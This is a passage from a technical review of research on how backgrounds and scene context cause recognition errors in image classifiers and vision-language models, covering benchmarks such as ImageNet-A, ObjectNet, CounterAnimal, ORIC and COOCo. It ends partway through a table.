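Cropping the photographs to the animal halved the percentage-point difference in error rates between new and familiar cameras, so the surrounding scenery did not cause all of it. Errors at familiar cameras fell by an even larger proportion, so the ratio of new-camera to familiar-camera errors rose slightly. A crop still contains some background, and it keeps other peculiarities of the camera, such as an infrared or white flash and the usual distance to the animals.

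Beery and colleagues say they tested generalisation to new environments, which differ in lighting as well as background. They also list blur, small animals, occlusion, camouflage and animals too close to fit in the frame as difficulties, and suggest that their models handle these better at familiar locations. At one new camera, the network mislabelled a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose as a raccoon, with a confidence of 0.84.

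The network may also have learned a separate prior for each camera. Beery and colleagues doubt that the mix of species explains the higher error, because the overall mix was similar in the two test sets. However, the mix varied a lot between cameras. A network that can recognise a camera by its background could learn that this camera mostly photographs opossums, which would be a true context effect and would help only at that camera. One could test for this by checking whether the network does especially badly on animals that are rare at a familiar camera but common at others.

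Using all the pictures from the training cameras instead of a quarter of them raised accuracy on crops from new cameras only slightly, from 80.6% to 83.4%. Increasing the number of training cameras from two to ten also made little difference, though Beery and colleagues expect that far more than ten would help.

Detecting the animals was easier than classifying them. Faster R-CNN's average precision was 77.1 at familiar cameras and 70.2 at new ones. The cameras take pictures in short bursts, and counting only the most confident detection in each burst raised the figures to 84.8 and 84.1. The detector could therefore still find animals against unfamiliar backgrounds.

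### Photographs chosen because they are odd or difficult

*Weakly-supervised learning of visual relations* (Peyre, Laptev and colleagues, 2017) introduced UnRel, a set of web photographs matching 76 unusual descriptions, such as "person ride dog" and "person on top of traffic light". The paper used them to test whether a program could find the two objects in a given relation, so its own results don't show whether networks misname the objects.

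The small drop that Bomatter and colleagues found for CRTNet on UnRel is more relevant, but it is weak evidence that context matters little in real photographs. A dog and a bicycle, for example, are both common in streets, and only the relation between them is odd. A network that relied on co-occurrence could still name both correctly. UnRel also lacks matching photographs of the same objects in ordinary relations.

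Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues built ImageNet-A in *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019). They downloaded pictures for 200 ImageNet categories and ran two ResNet-50 networks on ten crops of each picture. They deleted a picture if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the right label more than 15% confidence, then chose 7,500 clear pictures by hand. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 passed the automatic filter and 80 made the final set. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, scored about 2% on ImageNet-A. Ordinary classifiers usually score at least 90% on standard pictures of the same categories, and Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that people score about 90% on ImageNet-A.

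Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate images and described several errors that seem to come from context. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels, dumpsters with garbage trucks, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. Other errors seemed to have other causes, such as relying on a dragonfly's colour and texture or mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman. The predicted label for a swimming alligator changed between "cliff", "lynx" and "fox squirrel" depending on the frame. If the water looked much the same in each frame, a fixed association with water can't explain those changes. Hendrycks and colleagues don't count the errors of each kind, so their examples don't show what share of the errors context causes.

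Later experiments give rough and conflicting estimates of how much the background contributes to these errors. *Characterizing and Improving the Robustness of Self-Supervised Learning through Background Augmentations* (2021) tested how much misleading backgrounds contributed to the errors and found a gain of 2.8 points for a ResNet-50 that had started at about 2.2%. Janouskova and colleagues got a much larger gain, almost 20 points, for ConvNeXt by cropping to the object. The gain for ResNet-50 may be small partly because the filter had already removed any picture that this type of network got right after a slight crop.

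In *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2021) attribute errors on ImageNet-A to large, cluttered or unusual backgrounds. They found that detectors did much better on the dataset than classifiers built on the same networks, with one detector reaching 53.95%. However, detectors also get extra training in locating objects, so reduced influence from the background may not explain the whole difference.

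Background seems to matter less in ordinary ImageNet photographs. For *ImageNet-X* (2022), Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues asked trained annotators to compare each of the 50,000 validation pictures with three typical pictures of its category and mark which of 16 factors differed, such as pose, texture or background. The researchers then identified the main difference for each picture and tested 2,200 models. Differences in texture, subcategory (such as an unusual breed) and occlusion were most strongly associated with errors. In one vision transformer, these were about twice as common among the errors as among all pictures. Models did comparatively well on pictures that differed mainly in background.

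The annotators marked the background as different in about 80% of the pictures, but a different background can still suit the object. A dog on another lawn, for example, would count as different. The result suggests that ordinary changes of scenery cause few errors, but it does not show what happens when an object is out of place. Pictures with several objects were among the harder ones.

### ObjectNet and the effects of cropping

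Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (*ObjectNet*, 2019) tried to control background, rotation and viewpoint in real photographs. They paid people to photograph objects in their own homes. Instructions on each person's phone specified one of four rooms, one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations, all chosen at random. The final set has 50,000 photographs of 313 kinds of household object. On the 113 kinds that are also ImageNet categories, six networks from 2012 to 2018 scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet.

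A chair in ObjectNet may be lying upside down in a bathroom and photographed from above. If a network misnames it, the cause could be the bathroom, the rotation or the camera angle. Barbu and colleagues report that varying each of these lowered accuracy, but the drop of 40 to 45 points combines all three effects with those of any other differences between ImageNet pictures and phone photographs taken at home.

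The rooms are a fairly mild test of context, because a banana in a bedroom is much less surprising than an elephant would be. Random placement also makes the room uninformative about the object rather than consistently misleading. Some associations remain, since people hold certain objects more often than others.

Borji's *Contemplating real-world object classification* argues that the original test confused two tasks. ImageNet pictures usually show one main object, but ObjectNet pictures often show several, and a classifier isn't told which one to name. Borji drew boxes around the labelled objects in 18,574 photographs and ran six networks on the crops. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had published for whole pictures. It was 20 to 30 points higher than Borji's own whole-picture results, which are a fairer comparison because they come from the same code.

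Cropping can raise accuracy without correcting any error caused by context. Suppose a photograph shows a banana beside a toaster, and a network labels it "toaster". The network may have recognised the toaster correctly, but the answer counts as wrong because the official label is "banana". Cropping to the banana removes the toaster, but it would also remove a kitchen or bathroom that had caused the network to misidentify the banana. The gain in accuracy therefore doesn't show whether the network had labelled a different object or misidentified the banana because of its surroundings.

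Accuracy on bananas had one of the larger gains, rising from 26.9% on whole pictures to 70.3% on crops. Safety pins were the easiest category for most of the networks, even in whole pictures. Borji noticed that these photographs usually showed a single pin, often in someone's hand, which suggests that competing objects cause many of the other errors.

Cropping also enlarges the object, which alone can raise accuracy on ObjectNet. A cleaner experiment would cover the competing objects but keep the room visible and the labelled object at its original size. Researchers could also accept the name of any object in the picture as correct, but Borji points out that ObjectNet has no labels for the other objects.

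Competing objects and misleading rooms don't explain the whole drop in accuracy. Borji estimates that accuracy would still be lower than on ImageNet even if the best published result improved by 25 points. Unusual rotations and viewpoints probably account for part of the rest, and Borji judged many of the pictures hard even for people.

### Animals on common and uncommon backgrounds

Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, measured how accurately one CLIP model recognised each kind of animal on different natural backgrounds. They took photographs from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, removed those in which the animal was unclear or mostly hidden, and labelled the backgrounds by hand.

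The CounterAnimal dataset covers 45 kinds of animal for which the model's accuracy varied by more than 5 points between backgrounds. For each animal, the "easy" group contains photographs with the background that had the highest accuracy, and the "hard" group contains those with the background that had the lowest. There are 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs in total. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow and 70.9% on grass.

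Wang and colleagues then tested other models, which had to choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels. The names in brackets are the collections of captioned images that the CLIP models were trained on. The last column is the error rate on hard pictures divided by the error rate on easy ones.

| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap in points | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (LAION-400M), used to choose the groups | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 | 1.9 |
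| CLIP ViT-L/14 (LAION-400M) | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 | 1.9 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 (OpenAI) | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 | 2.0 |
| CLIP ViT-H/14 (DFN-5B) | 88.6% | 79.1% | 9.4 | 1.8 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 59.6% | 39.2% | 20.3 | 1.5 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 81.4% | 66.1% | 15.4 | 1.8 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 | 1.7 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet | 88.6% | 80.5% | 8.1 | 1.7 |

Larger CLIP models and those trained on carefully filtered images had smaller gaps, but more training images alone did not reliably help. Wang and colleagues conclude that these backgrounds affect ImageNet models less than they affect CLIP models. Among models with similar accuracy on easy pictures, the ImageNet models' gaps are roughly 1 to 5 points smaller.

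This comparison favours ImageNet models because Wang and colleagues chose the hard backgrounds using a CLIP model's failures. ImageNet-A has the opposite bias, since its creators chose pictures that ImageNet models got wrong. *From What to How* (2025), which uses a different set of misleading pictures, found CLIP more robust to spurious correlations than linear classifiers. The ranking of the two kinds of model therefore seems to depend on how researchers select the test pictures.

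The choice of groups also makes it hard to attribute the gap to backgrounds, because anything that made pictures difficult for the original CLIP model could have put them in the hard group. That model recognised 87.8% of vultures against the sky but 41.8% of those in trees. Vultures in the sky are usually flying with their wings spread, while those in trees are perched and perhaps partly hidden by branches.

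Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, tested how much of the gap remains without the background. They cut out the animals automatically, enlarged them and placed them on plain grey. The gap for a large CLIP model fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version that can focus on a marked region without hiding the rest, it fell only from 17.0 to 15.2. Rubinstein and colleagues conclude that factors other than the background account for perhaps 8 to 10 points of the gap. Enlarging the animals may also have narrowed the gap, so this test doesn't measure context's exact share either.

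*Concept Regions Matter* reports an even smaller role for backgrounds. Its method groups similar patches of an image, hides each group from CLIP in turn, and measures how much the score for CLIP's chosen label falls. It counts an error as background-driven if the patches that matter most lie mainly in the background. By this measure, backgrounds caused 6.2% of CLIP's errors on the easy pictures and 7.3% on the hard ones. About 60% of the errors on CounterAnimal were confusions between similar animals, such as a jaguar labelled "cheetah".

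This method probably misses some context effects. Suppose a cheetah's spots fit "cheetah" and "snow leopard" about equally well, and snow in the photo leads CLIP to choose "snow leopard". Hiding the animal would lower the "snow leopard" score far more than hiding the snow would, so the method would attribute the error to the animal. But without the snow, CLIP might have chosen the right label. A better test would measure how much hiding each region changes the difference between the scores for the wrong and right labels.

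The same paper introduces a successor to CounterAnimal, called COVAR, which varies background, viewpoint and scale separately. On images with changed backgrounds, a CLIP model's accuracy was on average 23.8 points lower than on the original photographs. An image-editing model made these backgrounds, which gives COVAR more control but may introduce editing artifacts.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) ranked each category's existing photographs by how strongly they show the usual cues, then compared accuracy at the two ends of the ranking across 89 models. Categories with large accuracy gaps in one model tended to have large gaps in others, with an average correlation of 0.69. Versions of CLIP showed a similar pattern on composite images.

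### Failures in systems people use

A failure in a deployed system shows that the problem occurs outside experiments, but it rarely comes with a controlled comparison. Clarifai missed the cow on the beach, for example, plausibly because of the beach. But Beery and colleagues show no crop of that cow and no picture of it on grass, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

Biologists who use software to sort camera-trap pictures have a better-documented problem. Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) report in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* that a model trained in one region sometimes loses accuracy "catastrophically" in another. They attribute this to changed backgrounds and to species that the model never saw in training. Only the first cause involves context, because a model can't name a species that isn't among its labels, whatever the background. They propose using a general animal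 detector to find the animals, then training a classifier on a small set of labelled pictures from the new region.

*WildIng* (2026) studies transfer between cameras in the African savanna and the American Southwest, and lists poor light, blur, occlusion and extreme close-ups as other difficulties. Stronger general-purpose models still make errors on the 20-camera collection. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), the best of five CLIP models reached 80.0% on it after further training.

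Like the pneumonia network, some systems for detecting COVID-19 failed in new hospitals. According to earlier research quoted by Youbi Idrissi and colleagues, they failed because they relied on confounding factors instead of signs of disease. This is stronger evidence of a shortcut than the Clarifai pictures. However, not all confounding factors are context, because they can include differences between groups of patients as well as features of the image outside the diseased area.

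Other errors could come from using too little context. Suppose a driver-assistance system follows a lorry loaded with traffic lights and treats them as working signals. Its detector has labelled the objects correctly, but the system does not take into account that they are cargo. A life-size picture of a person on the side of a bus may also look exactly like a person, and only the surroundings show that nobody is standing there. If the detector gives the lights or the picture the same label when the background is cropped out, training it to ignore backgrounds would not prevent the error.

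## Tests of current vision-language models on unexpected objects

A classifier has to choose one label for a picture from a set that might include "train", "desk" and "bookcase". People can ask a vision-language model a narrower question, such as "Is there a train in the image?" The answer is then "yes" or "no", and the relevant prior is how often a train is present when someone asks about one in that kind of scene.

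Suppose a model is asked whether a picture of an office contains a train, and the correct answer is "yes" for 2% of such pictures. Suppose also that a small shape on a shelf is 20 times more probable if the picture contains a train than if it doesn't. When the model sees such a shape, the odds of a train are 20 × 2/98, or about 0.4 to 1, so the best answer is "no", even though it is wrong for the rare office that has a toy train. Researchers score missed objects and false reports separately, because a model that always answers "yes" never misses an object but falsely reports every absent one.

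*Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models* (Li, Du and colleagues, 2023) explains that a typical vision-language model combines an image encoder with a language model and a component that translates between them. The encoder learns from pictures which objects appear together, and the language model adds a second source of expectations by learning this from text.

*Contextual Inference from Single Objects in Vision-Language Models* (Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig, 2026) tested the language models from two vision-language models without any pictures. Each prompt said that an image showed an object, such as a stove, and asked which of eight kinds of scene it was. In 79% of cases, one language model chose a scene where the object occurs, and the other did so in 94%. A vision-language model could therefore associate stoves with kitchens even if its image encoder had never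 learned the connection. If the encoder and the language model both favour the expected object, the same context may influence the answer twice.

Li, Du and colleagues built POPE, the older test of falsely reported objects, from 500 COCO photographs. Models answer yes or no to whether a named object is in the picture. One early model, InstructBLIP, answered 88.7% of the questions correctly when the absent objects were chosen at random, but 74.4% when they were objects that often appear with those in the picture. Three other models said "yes" to more than 95% of the questions even in the random version, so their results are little help in measuring the effect of context.

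### How ORIC chooses its questions

Li, Ling and colleagues built ORIC to test whether models miss unexpected objects and whether they report plausible objects that are absent. POPE doesn't select present objects for being out of place. To find unexpected objects, the ORIC team gave GPT-5 the names of the larger objects in a COCO photograph, without the picture, and asked whether a smaller object would be there. The object became a candidate if GPT-5 answered "no". To find plausible absent objects, they took a visually similar photograph and ranked the objects missing from it by how well CLIP matched the photograph to a sentence such as "an image contains an oven". This gave 2,000 questions about 1,000 photographs, and the correct answer to half of the questions is "yes".

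Every question uses a scene meant to suggest the wrong answer, so a model would lose marks by relying on even a correct prior. The test therefore can't show whether a model's prior is accurate.

Li, Ling and colleagues tested 18 vision-language models on ORIC, along with two detectors that can search for any named object. Their main score is F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, computed separately for "yes" and "no" and then averaged. The best model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, scored 79.6 and GPT-5 scored 78.6, compared with 88.0 and 88.6 on POPE. Llama-3.2-11B-Vision output "no" for every question and scored 33.3. The detectors scored about 72.

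GPT-5 missed 29% of the unexpected objects and wrongly reported about 13% of the absent ones as present. (The published table implies 11.4% for absent objects, but that doesn't agree with the table's overall accuracy.) The tested version dates from August 2025, and stronger models have since replaced it.

### How much of the ORIC result is due to context

In a pilot with 50 questions from POPE, Li, Ling and colleagues kept each picture but changed the object in the question. For a picture of a baseball field, they replaced "baseball bat" with "vehicle", which was also present but less expected. Four models had F1 scores of 96 to 100 on the original questions and 58 to 61 on the new ones. Li, Ling and colleagues argue that visual difficulty can't explain the drop, because the pictures were identical.

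But the objects were different, and a bat in a player's hands and a vehicle at the edge of the field can differ in size, sharpness and how much of them is visible. The original questions were also unusually easy, since the same four models scored only 87 to 89 on all of POPE. With 50 questions, the margin of error around a score of 60 is about 14 points either way. The models scored much higher on the full ORIC test, 75 to 80, so the pilot probably exaggerates the effect.

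Some of the absent objects also resemble something in the picture. In one pilot example, the photograph shows a cow in a field and the question is about a sheep. A wrong "yes" may come from the association between sheep and fields, or from confusing the cow with a sheep. CLIP's ranking can't separate these causes, because a cow that looks like a sheep could raise the score for "sheep", as the field does.

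Li, Ling and colleagues made a better comparison by replacing their selected objects with random ones. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Model | Present, random | Present, unexpected | Absent, random | Absent, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 81.5 | 71.9 | 96.1 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 83.0 | 74.3 | 97.2 | 83.9 |
| InternVL3-9B | 80.9 | 68.8 | 97.8 | 81.8 |
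| Emu3-Chat | 67.3 | 48.8 | 97.3 | 81.2 |
| Grounding DINO 1.5 Pro (detector) | 95.5 | 91.6 | 85.5 | 53.1 |

GPT-5 missed 18% of the random objects and 28% of the unexpected ones, so about two thirds of its misses on unexpected objects would probably have happened with ordinary objects too. The choice of objects mattered far more when they were absent. GPT-5 reported 4% of the random absent objects and 16% of the plausible ones, about four times the rate, though some of these false reports may be confusions like the cow and the sheep.

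GPT-5 had also chosen the unexpected objects, which might have put it at a disadvantage because they were unexpected for GPT-5 itself. But it lost 10 points, about the same as Qwen3-VL and InternVL3, so much the same objects seem to be unexpected for different models.

Small objects, less than 24 pixels square, make up 45% of the objects in ORIC and 28% of those in POPE. From the published figures for each size, we can estimate that GPT-5 finds about 88% of the objects in POPE and 72% of those in ORIC. If POPE had ORIC's mix of sizes, GPT-5 would still find about 85% of its objects, so the different mix accounts for only about 3 of the 16 percentage points between the benchmarks.

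Within each size class, GPT-5 still did worse on ORIC. It found 68% of small objects on ORIC and 78% on POPE, and 84% of large objects on ORIC and 94% on POPE. The gap for large objects suggests that GPT-5 gives context too much weight, since a rational prior should do little harm when an object is large and clear, but it could also come from a remaining difference in size. "Large" here begins at 96 by 96 pixels, about 3% of a 640-by-480 photograph. ORIC draws its objects from the smaller half in each picture, so many of its large objects are probably close to that minimum, while a large object in POPE can fill the frame.

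Faulty labels seem to be a minor problem. Li, Ling and colleagues checked 300 questions by hand and found six errors. They judged another 125 to be only borderline cases of a conflict between object and scene, so the test mixes strong and weak violations. They also had people answer 200 of the questions. When those answers replaced the COCO labels, Qwen3-VL scored 78.6, close to its score on the full test.

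Li, Ling and colleagues also sorted errors that persisted through four wordings of the question. They concluded that expectations from the whole scene cause the most trouble, more than those from particular objects. Such errors made up 46% to 50% of the total for the three best models. But the questions they had checked by hand contained scene-based conflicts in about the same proportion, 49%, so these conflicts don't seem especially hard. If anything, the models had more trouble with nearly complete sets, such as a place setting that lacks only a fork. These were 11% of the checked questions and 16% to 22% of the errors. (The published counts add up to 50 errors per model, although the text says 100.)

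### Naming objects that someone has replaced

Merlo and colleagues asked models to name an object instead of confirming it. To build the COOCo dataset, they took COCO photographs without people or animals and used an image generator to replace one object, such as a laptop in an office, with another of similar real-world size. The dataset has 18,395 pictures, including the original photographs and versions with the object removed but not replaced.

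The substitutes differ in how closely they are related to the scene. Merlo and colleagues measured this by comparing lists of numbers that represent the meanings of words. By this measure, "laptop" is closer to "office" than "ham" is. They then gave six fairly small models (0.5 to 7 billion weights) the object's location and asked them to name the object.

| Object in the picture | Approximate accuracy |
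|---|---|
| The original | 80% |
| A new object of the same type | 80% |
| A different object, highly related to the scene | 50% |
| A different object, moderately related | 40% |
| A different object, hardly related | 40% |

About 30 of the 40 points are lost even when the new object suits the scene. Painting in an object doesn't by itself explain this loss, because the models recognised newly painted objects of the original type as well as the originals. The originals came from a few common COCO categories, while the substitutes came from a catalogue of 1,854 kinds of object, some of which are presumably harder to draw, recognise or call by the expected name. The scoring was fairly strict, so for a car it accepted "SUV" but not "truck".

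How well the object fits can account for at most the remaining 10 points, and that decline isn't smooth. On another measure, which also compares the answer with the object's pixels, four of the six models did as well with hardly related objects as with moderately related ones, or slightly better.

The pictures may have distorted the result. Merlo and colleagues used another vision-language model, LLaVA, to check that each picture contained the intended object. LLaVA may have accepted badly drawn objects that the other models had no reasonable chance of naming, or rejected good drawings of objects that were unexpected in the scene, which would have removed some of the most important cases from the dataset. The effect of fit also appeared in the VISIONS photographs, which avoid both problems, but Merlo and colleagues tested only their smallest model on them.

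Covering parts of the pictures with random noise gave more direct evidence of the effect of context. For objects hardly related to the scene, accuracy kept rising as the noise hid more of the surroundings, as expected if the surroundings were misleading. Part of the benefit must have another cause, because moderate noise around the object also helped with the original objects. The models were given only the coordinates of the object to name, and a clear patch in a noisy picture is easier to find.

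Noise on the object had the opposite effect. At the moderate noise level, accuracy fell to about 50% for original objects and to nearly zero for all the different ones. Accuracy for the original objects was about the same when the noise covered the whole picture, so their advantage didn't come from a clear view of the room. At the highest noise level, a clear background did help models recognize the original objects, presumably because a model can guess "laptop" from an office.

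### What happens inside the models

Attention, the operation that passes information between patches, roughly indicates which parts of a picture a model uses. Merlo and colleagues measured it in the smallest LLaVA-OneVision model as the model produced the object's name, and divided the attention on the object by the attention on everything else.

The ratio was highest in the middle layers, and higher when the answer was correct. It was also higher for objects that were less related to the scene, even when the model misnamed them. The model may therefore detect that an object is unusual for the scene without identifying it. This resembles the human brain's response to mismatched materials, which can occur with little effect on naming.

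Among correctly named objects in the altered pictures, attention fell as the object's fit with the scene improved, then rose slightly for the objects that fit best. Attention was lowest about three quarters of the way along the scale of fit, and about two thirds of the way along in VISIONS. Merlo and colleagues compare this pattern with an eye-movement study in which people looked more at both highly expected and highly unexpected objects.

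These measurements are correlations. More attention to an object might help the model name it, or clear objects might both attract attention and be easy to name. Changing the attention and checking whether the name changes would distinguish these explanations.

When noise hid the object, the correct answers were also closer in meaning to the name of the scene. Merlo and colleagues interpret this as the model using context to compensate. Some of this effect would occur anyway, because a guess based on the scene is most likely to be right when the object belongs there. Counting only correct answers therefore selects objects that suit their scenes.

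Vilas and colleagues instead tested whether models can infer a scene from a single object. They took 2,392 objects from Greene's labelled photographs and covered everything except the object in plain grey. LLaVA-1.5 and InternVL3.5 then had to choose among eight kinds of scene. They chose the right one for 59% and 53% of the objects, compared with 12.5% for guessing. Both scored about 85% when any scene where the object occurs counted as correct. The models could therefore often infer a scene from one object, and they did so best with objects found almost exclusively in one kind of scene.

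Even when the models misnamed the object, LLaVA chose the right scene 42% of the time and InternVL 31% of the time. The shape or texture of an unrecognised object apparently carries some information about where such things are found.

The effect of the background on naming differed sharply between the two models:

| Model | Object named correctly in its full scene | Object named correctly on grey |
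|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 62% | 71% |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 91% | 76% |

All of these objects were in their usual scenes, so knowing what each scene usually contains should have helped. It was especially useful in this multiple-choice test because the seven wrong answers were typical of the seven other kinds of scene. A model could recognise a kitchen and pick the only kitchen object on the list without finding it in the picture. InternVL's 91% may partly reflect this shortcut. LLaVA did worse even though the same shortcut was available, possibly because the question didn't say where in the picture the object was. If so, its errors came from failing to find the target among other objects, not from a wrong expectation about the scene.

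Vilas and colleagues also compared the models' internal representations of the same object with and without its background. They measured cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. Similarity averaged 0.57 across all layers for LLaVA and 0.68 for InternVL. The background therefore changes how these models represent the object itself, as well as any expectation they apply later. Some of the change may come from the grey that replaced the background, because a grey background is also unusual.

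Objects whose descriptions changed less were easier for both models to name, even after Vilas and colleagues controlled for object size. From the first layer onwards, the object's own patches in both models also contained information about the kind of scene.

### Models from late 2026

ORIC and COOCo cover models that newer ones have overtaken, and most tests of newer models measure other things. *Can Vision-Language Models Truly Understand Images?* (2026) is the closest of these in subject. It uses counterintuitive pictures and concludes that models have trouble classifying objects that break the usual patterns of co-occurrence, but its commercial models include GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are older than GPT-5. Most models also got only about 30% of the colour questions right, so unusual combinations of objects are not the only difficulty in these pictures.

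*HumanSightBench* (2026) includes a recent model, GPT-6 Astra, which came first outright in 11 of 21 visual abilities. The remaining weaknesses were spread across locating things, reading text, following movement and understanding space. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models and found that 20% involved misidentifying an object, a person or a person's role. Neither breakdown separates mistakes caused by the surroundings from mistakes about objects that were hard to see.

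There is also evidence that the problem has shrunk in ordinary pictures. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) found that older models' recognition errors declined over time and all the models recognised objects in COCO photographs well. The Gemini model it tested never mentioned an object with no basis in the picture. It did describe a lamp as a second gun, but the study counted this as a recognition error because the model had misidentified a real object. ORIC counts a "yes" to an absent object as a false report whether the model misread a real object or invented one, so the two studies' rates are not comparable.

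The most recent evidence on easy questions is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026). The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and visual perception accounted for 73% of all the models' wrong answers. Extra reasoning helped much less with visual questions than with text. This shows that visual perception is still a weak point, but the test doesn't isolate the effect of scene context, because Kelly and colleagues sorted the questions by skill, such as counting or naming colours, and kept a starting question only if at least one of five models had failed it.

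In one question, the model must count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. A model could get this wrong because it associates hot coffee with steam, because the steam is faint, or because it counts badly. Telling these causes apart would require a second picture with the same mugs and equally visible steam, in a setting where nobody would expect hot drinks.

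## Studies that change training or architecture to reduce context errors

If training that reduces a network's use of context also makes it less accurate on ordinary photographs, the context was probably helping. But retraining can lower accuracy for other reasons, such as flaws in edited training pictures, so these studies need controls, like tests of networks that are already trained.

### Training on random backgrounds

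Xiao and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on Mixed-Rand, the version of ImageNet-9 in which each object has a background from a random class. They trained other networks on the original pictures and on Mixed-Same, where each swapped background comes from the same class as the object. The table gives each network's accuracy.

| Training pictures | Originals | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Mixed-Next | Objects on black |
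|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 86.0 | 73.8 | 53.6 | 48.8 | 63.2 |
| Mixed-Same | 75.0 | 74.4 | 51.4 | 45.4 | 61.7 |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2 | 71.3 | 71.5 | 71.1 | 74.9 |
| About four times as many originals | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 71.2 | 84.1 |

Training on images with random backgrounds instead of the original images raised accuracy by 17.3 points on Mixed-Rand, according to the paper's text (its table implies 18.0). It raised accuracy by 22.3 points on Mixed-Next, where the background consistently suggests a wrong class, but lowered it by 12.7 points on the original images.

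Which network is better therefore depends on how often objects are out of place. In a test that combined original pictures with Mixed-Rand composites, the ordinary network would score higher as long as composites made up less than about 41% of the images.

The 12.7-point loss probably overstates how much the original backgrounds helped. The network trained on Mixed-Same, which has equally rough cut-outs but backgrounds that still indicate the class, scored only 1.8 points higher on the originals than the network trained on Mixed-Rand. Most of the loss therefore seems to come from training on edited pictures, though some may still come from lost context, because Mixed-Same can put a parrot in a penguin's surroundings.

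When objects were shown on black, the network trained on Mixed-Same correctly classified 61.7% of them, and the one trained on Mixed-Rand 74.9%. This suggests that matching backgrounds can keep a network from learning what objects look like. The gap may also arise because black is itself an unusual background, which would disrupt a network more if it relies heavily on backgrounds.

The network trained on about four times as many original photographs did slightly better on Mixed-Rand and Mixed-Next than the one trained on random backgrounds, and far better on the original photographs. It still relied on backgrounds, but its evidence from the objects was apparently strong enough to outweigh most misleading backgrounds.

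### Separating an object from its usual companion

Singh, Mahajan and colleagues (2020), in *Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*, tried to improve recognition of objects shown without the things they usually appear with, while keeping the benefit of context in other images. For example, their COCO training set has 2,180 pictures of skis with a person and only 29 without one.

To find such pairs, they divided a trained network's average probability for "skis" in pictures of skis with people by its average in pictures of skis without people. They calculated the same ratio for other pairs of categories and chose the 20 pairs with the highest ratios.

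The network's last layer computes a score for each label from 2,048 numbers that describe the picture. Singh and colleagues split these numbers into two halves. When a training picture shows skis without a person, the method replaces the second half with its recent average and updates only the weights for the first half. Every other picture trains both halves. The first half therefore has to learn to recognise skis without a person present, while the second can still represent the people around them. The network uses both halves for every test picture.

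The method also gives the rare pictures more weight in training, based on the square root of the imbalance. For skis, the weight is √(2,180/29), or about 8.7.

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the experiments from scratch for *[Re] Don't Judge an Object by Its Context*. The table gives the mean average precision (AP) from both papers for the 20 categories. Here AP measures how well the network ranks whole images by their score for a label.

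| Training method | Companion absent, original study | Companion absent, replication | Companion present, original study | Companion present, replication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 24.5 | 23.9 | 66.2 | 65.0 |
| Split features | 28.8 | 28.1 | 66.0 | 64.8 |
| Tenfold weight on the rare pictures | 30.4 | 28.5 | 60.8 | 60.0 |
| Removing pictures that show both objects | 28.4 | 29.0 | 28.7 | 59.6 |

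Splitting the features raised the score by about 4 points when the companion was absent and lowered it by only 0.2 when the companion was present. Giving the rare pictures ten times the weight produced about the same gain but a loss of 5 points when the companion was present. Both studies found a substantial loss from removing the pictures that show both objects, though their estimates of its size differ widely.

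In the replication, splitting the features without the extra weighting gave 23.6 on objects without their companions, slightly worse than ordinary training. The extra weighting without the split gave 24.0, so the method needs both. Kim and colleagues found no gain on a set of animal pictures labelled with attributes such as "spots".

The large gap between the "absent" and "present" columns does not measure how much networks depend on context, because precision also depends on how many test pictures contain the object. The test set has 984 pictures of skis with a person, 9 of skis alone and 39,511 without skis. If a classifier finds half the ski pictures of each kind and wrongly flags 40 pictures without skis, its precision is about 92% for skis with people and 10% for skis alone, although it recognises both equally well. Comparing methods within a column avoids this problem.

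Singh and colleagues report a gain of 24.2 points for skis without people, but they measured it on only nine test pictures. They also note that photographs of skateboards without riders show the boards from more varied angles. Some of the method's gain may therefore come from learning unusual views of the objects.

### Pasting training objects where they belong

Pasted objects can also serve as extra training examples. Dvornik, Mairal and Schmid (2018), in *Modeling Visual Context is Key to Augmenting Object Detection Datasets*, first pasted PASCAL objects at random positions, as Dwibedi and colleagues had done with grocery products. Training on these images did not improve their detector, however they blended the edges. They suggest that the scene matters more for finding any boat or bird than for finding one particular product, which depends mostly on the product's appearance.

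They then trained a second network to choose where to paste objects. The network takes the area around a box, with the inside blanked out, and predicts which category belongs there. For each picture, the program tries 200 random boxes, keeps those where some category scores above 0.8, and pastes in up to two matching objects.

With a separate detector for each of the 20 categories, this raised mean AP to 62.0, 4 points higher than without pasting and 5 points higher than with pasting at random positions. The gain was only 1.3 points for a single detector trained on all the categories, which had far more training data.

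Further tests on five categories help separate the effects of context from those of editing artifacts. The averages below are calculated from the published results for each category, because the paper's printed averages for the first two rows are about 2 points too low.

| Training pictures | Mean AP |
|---|---|
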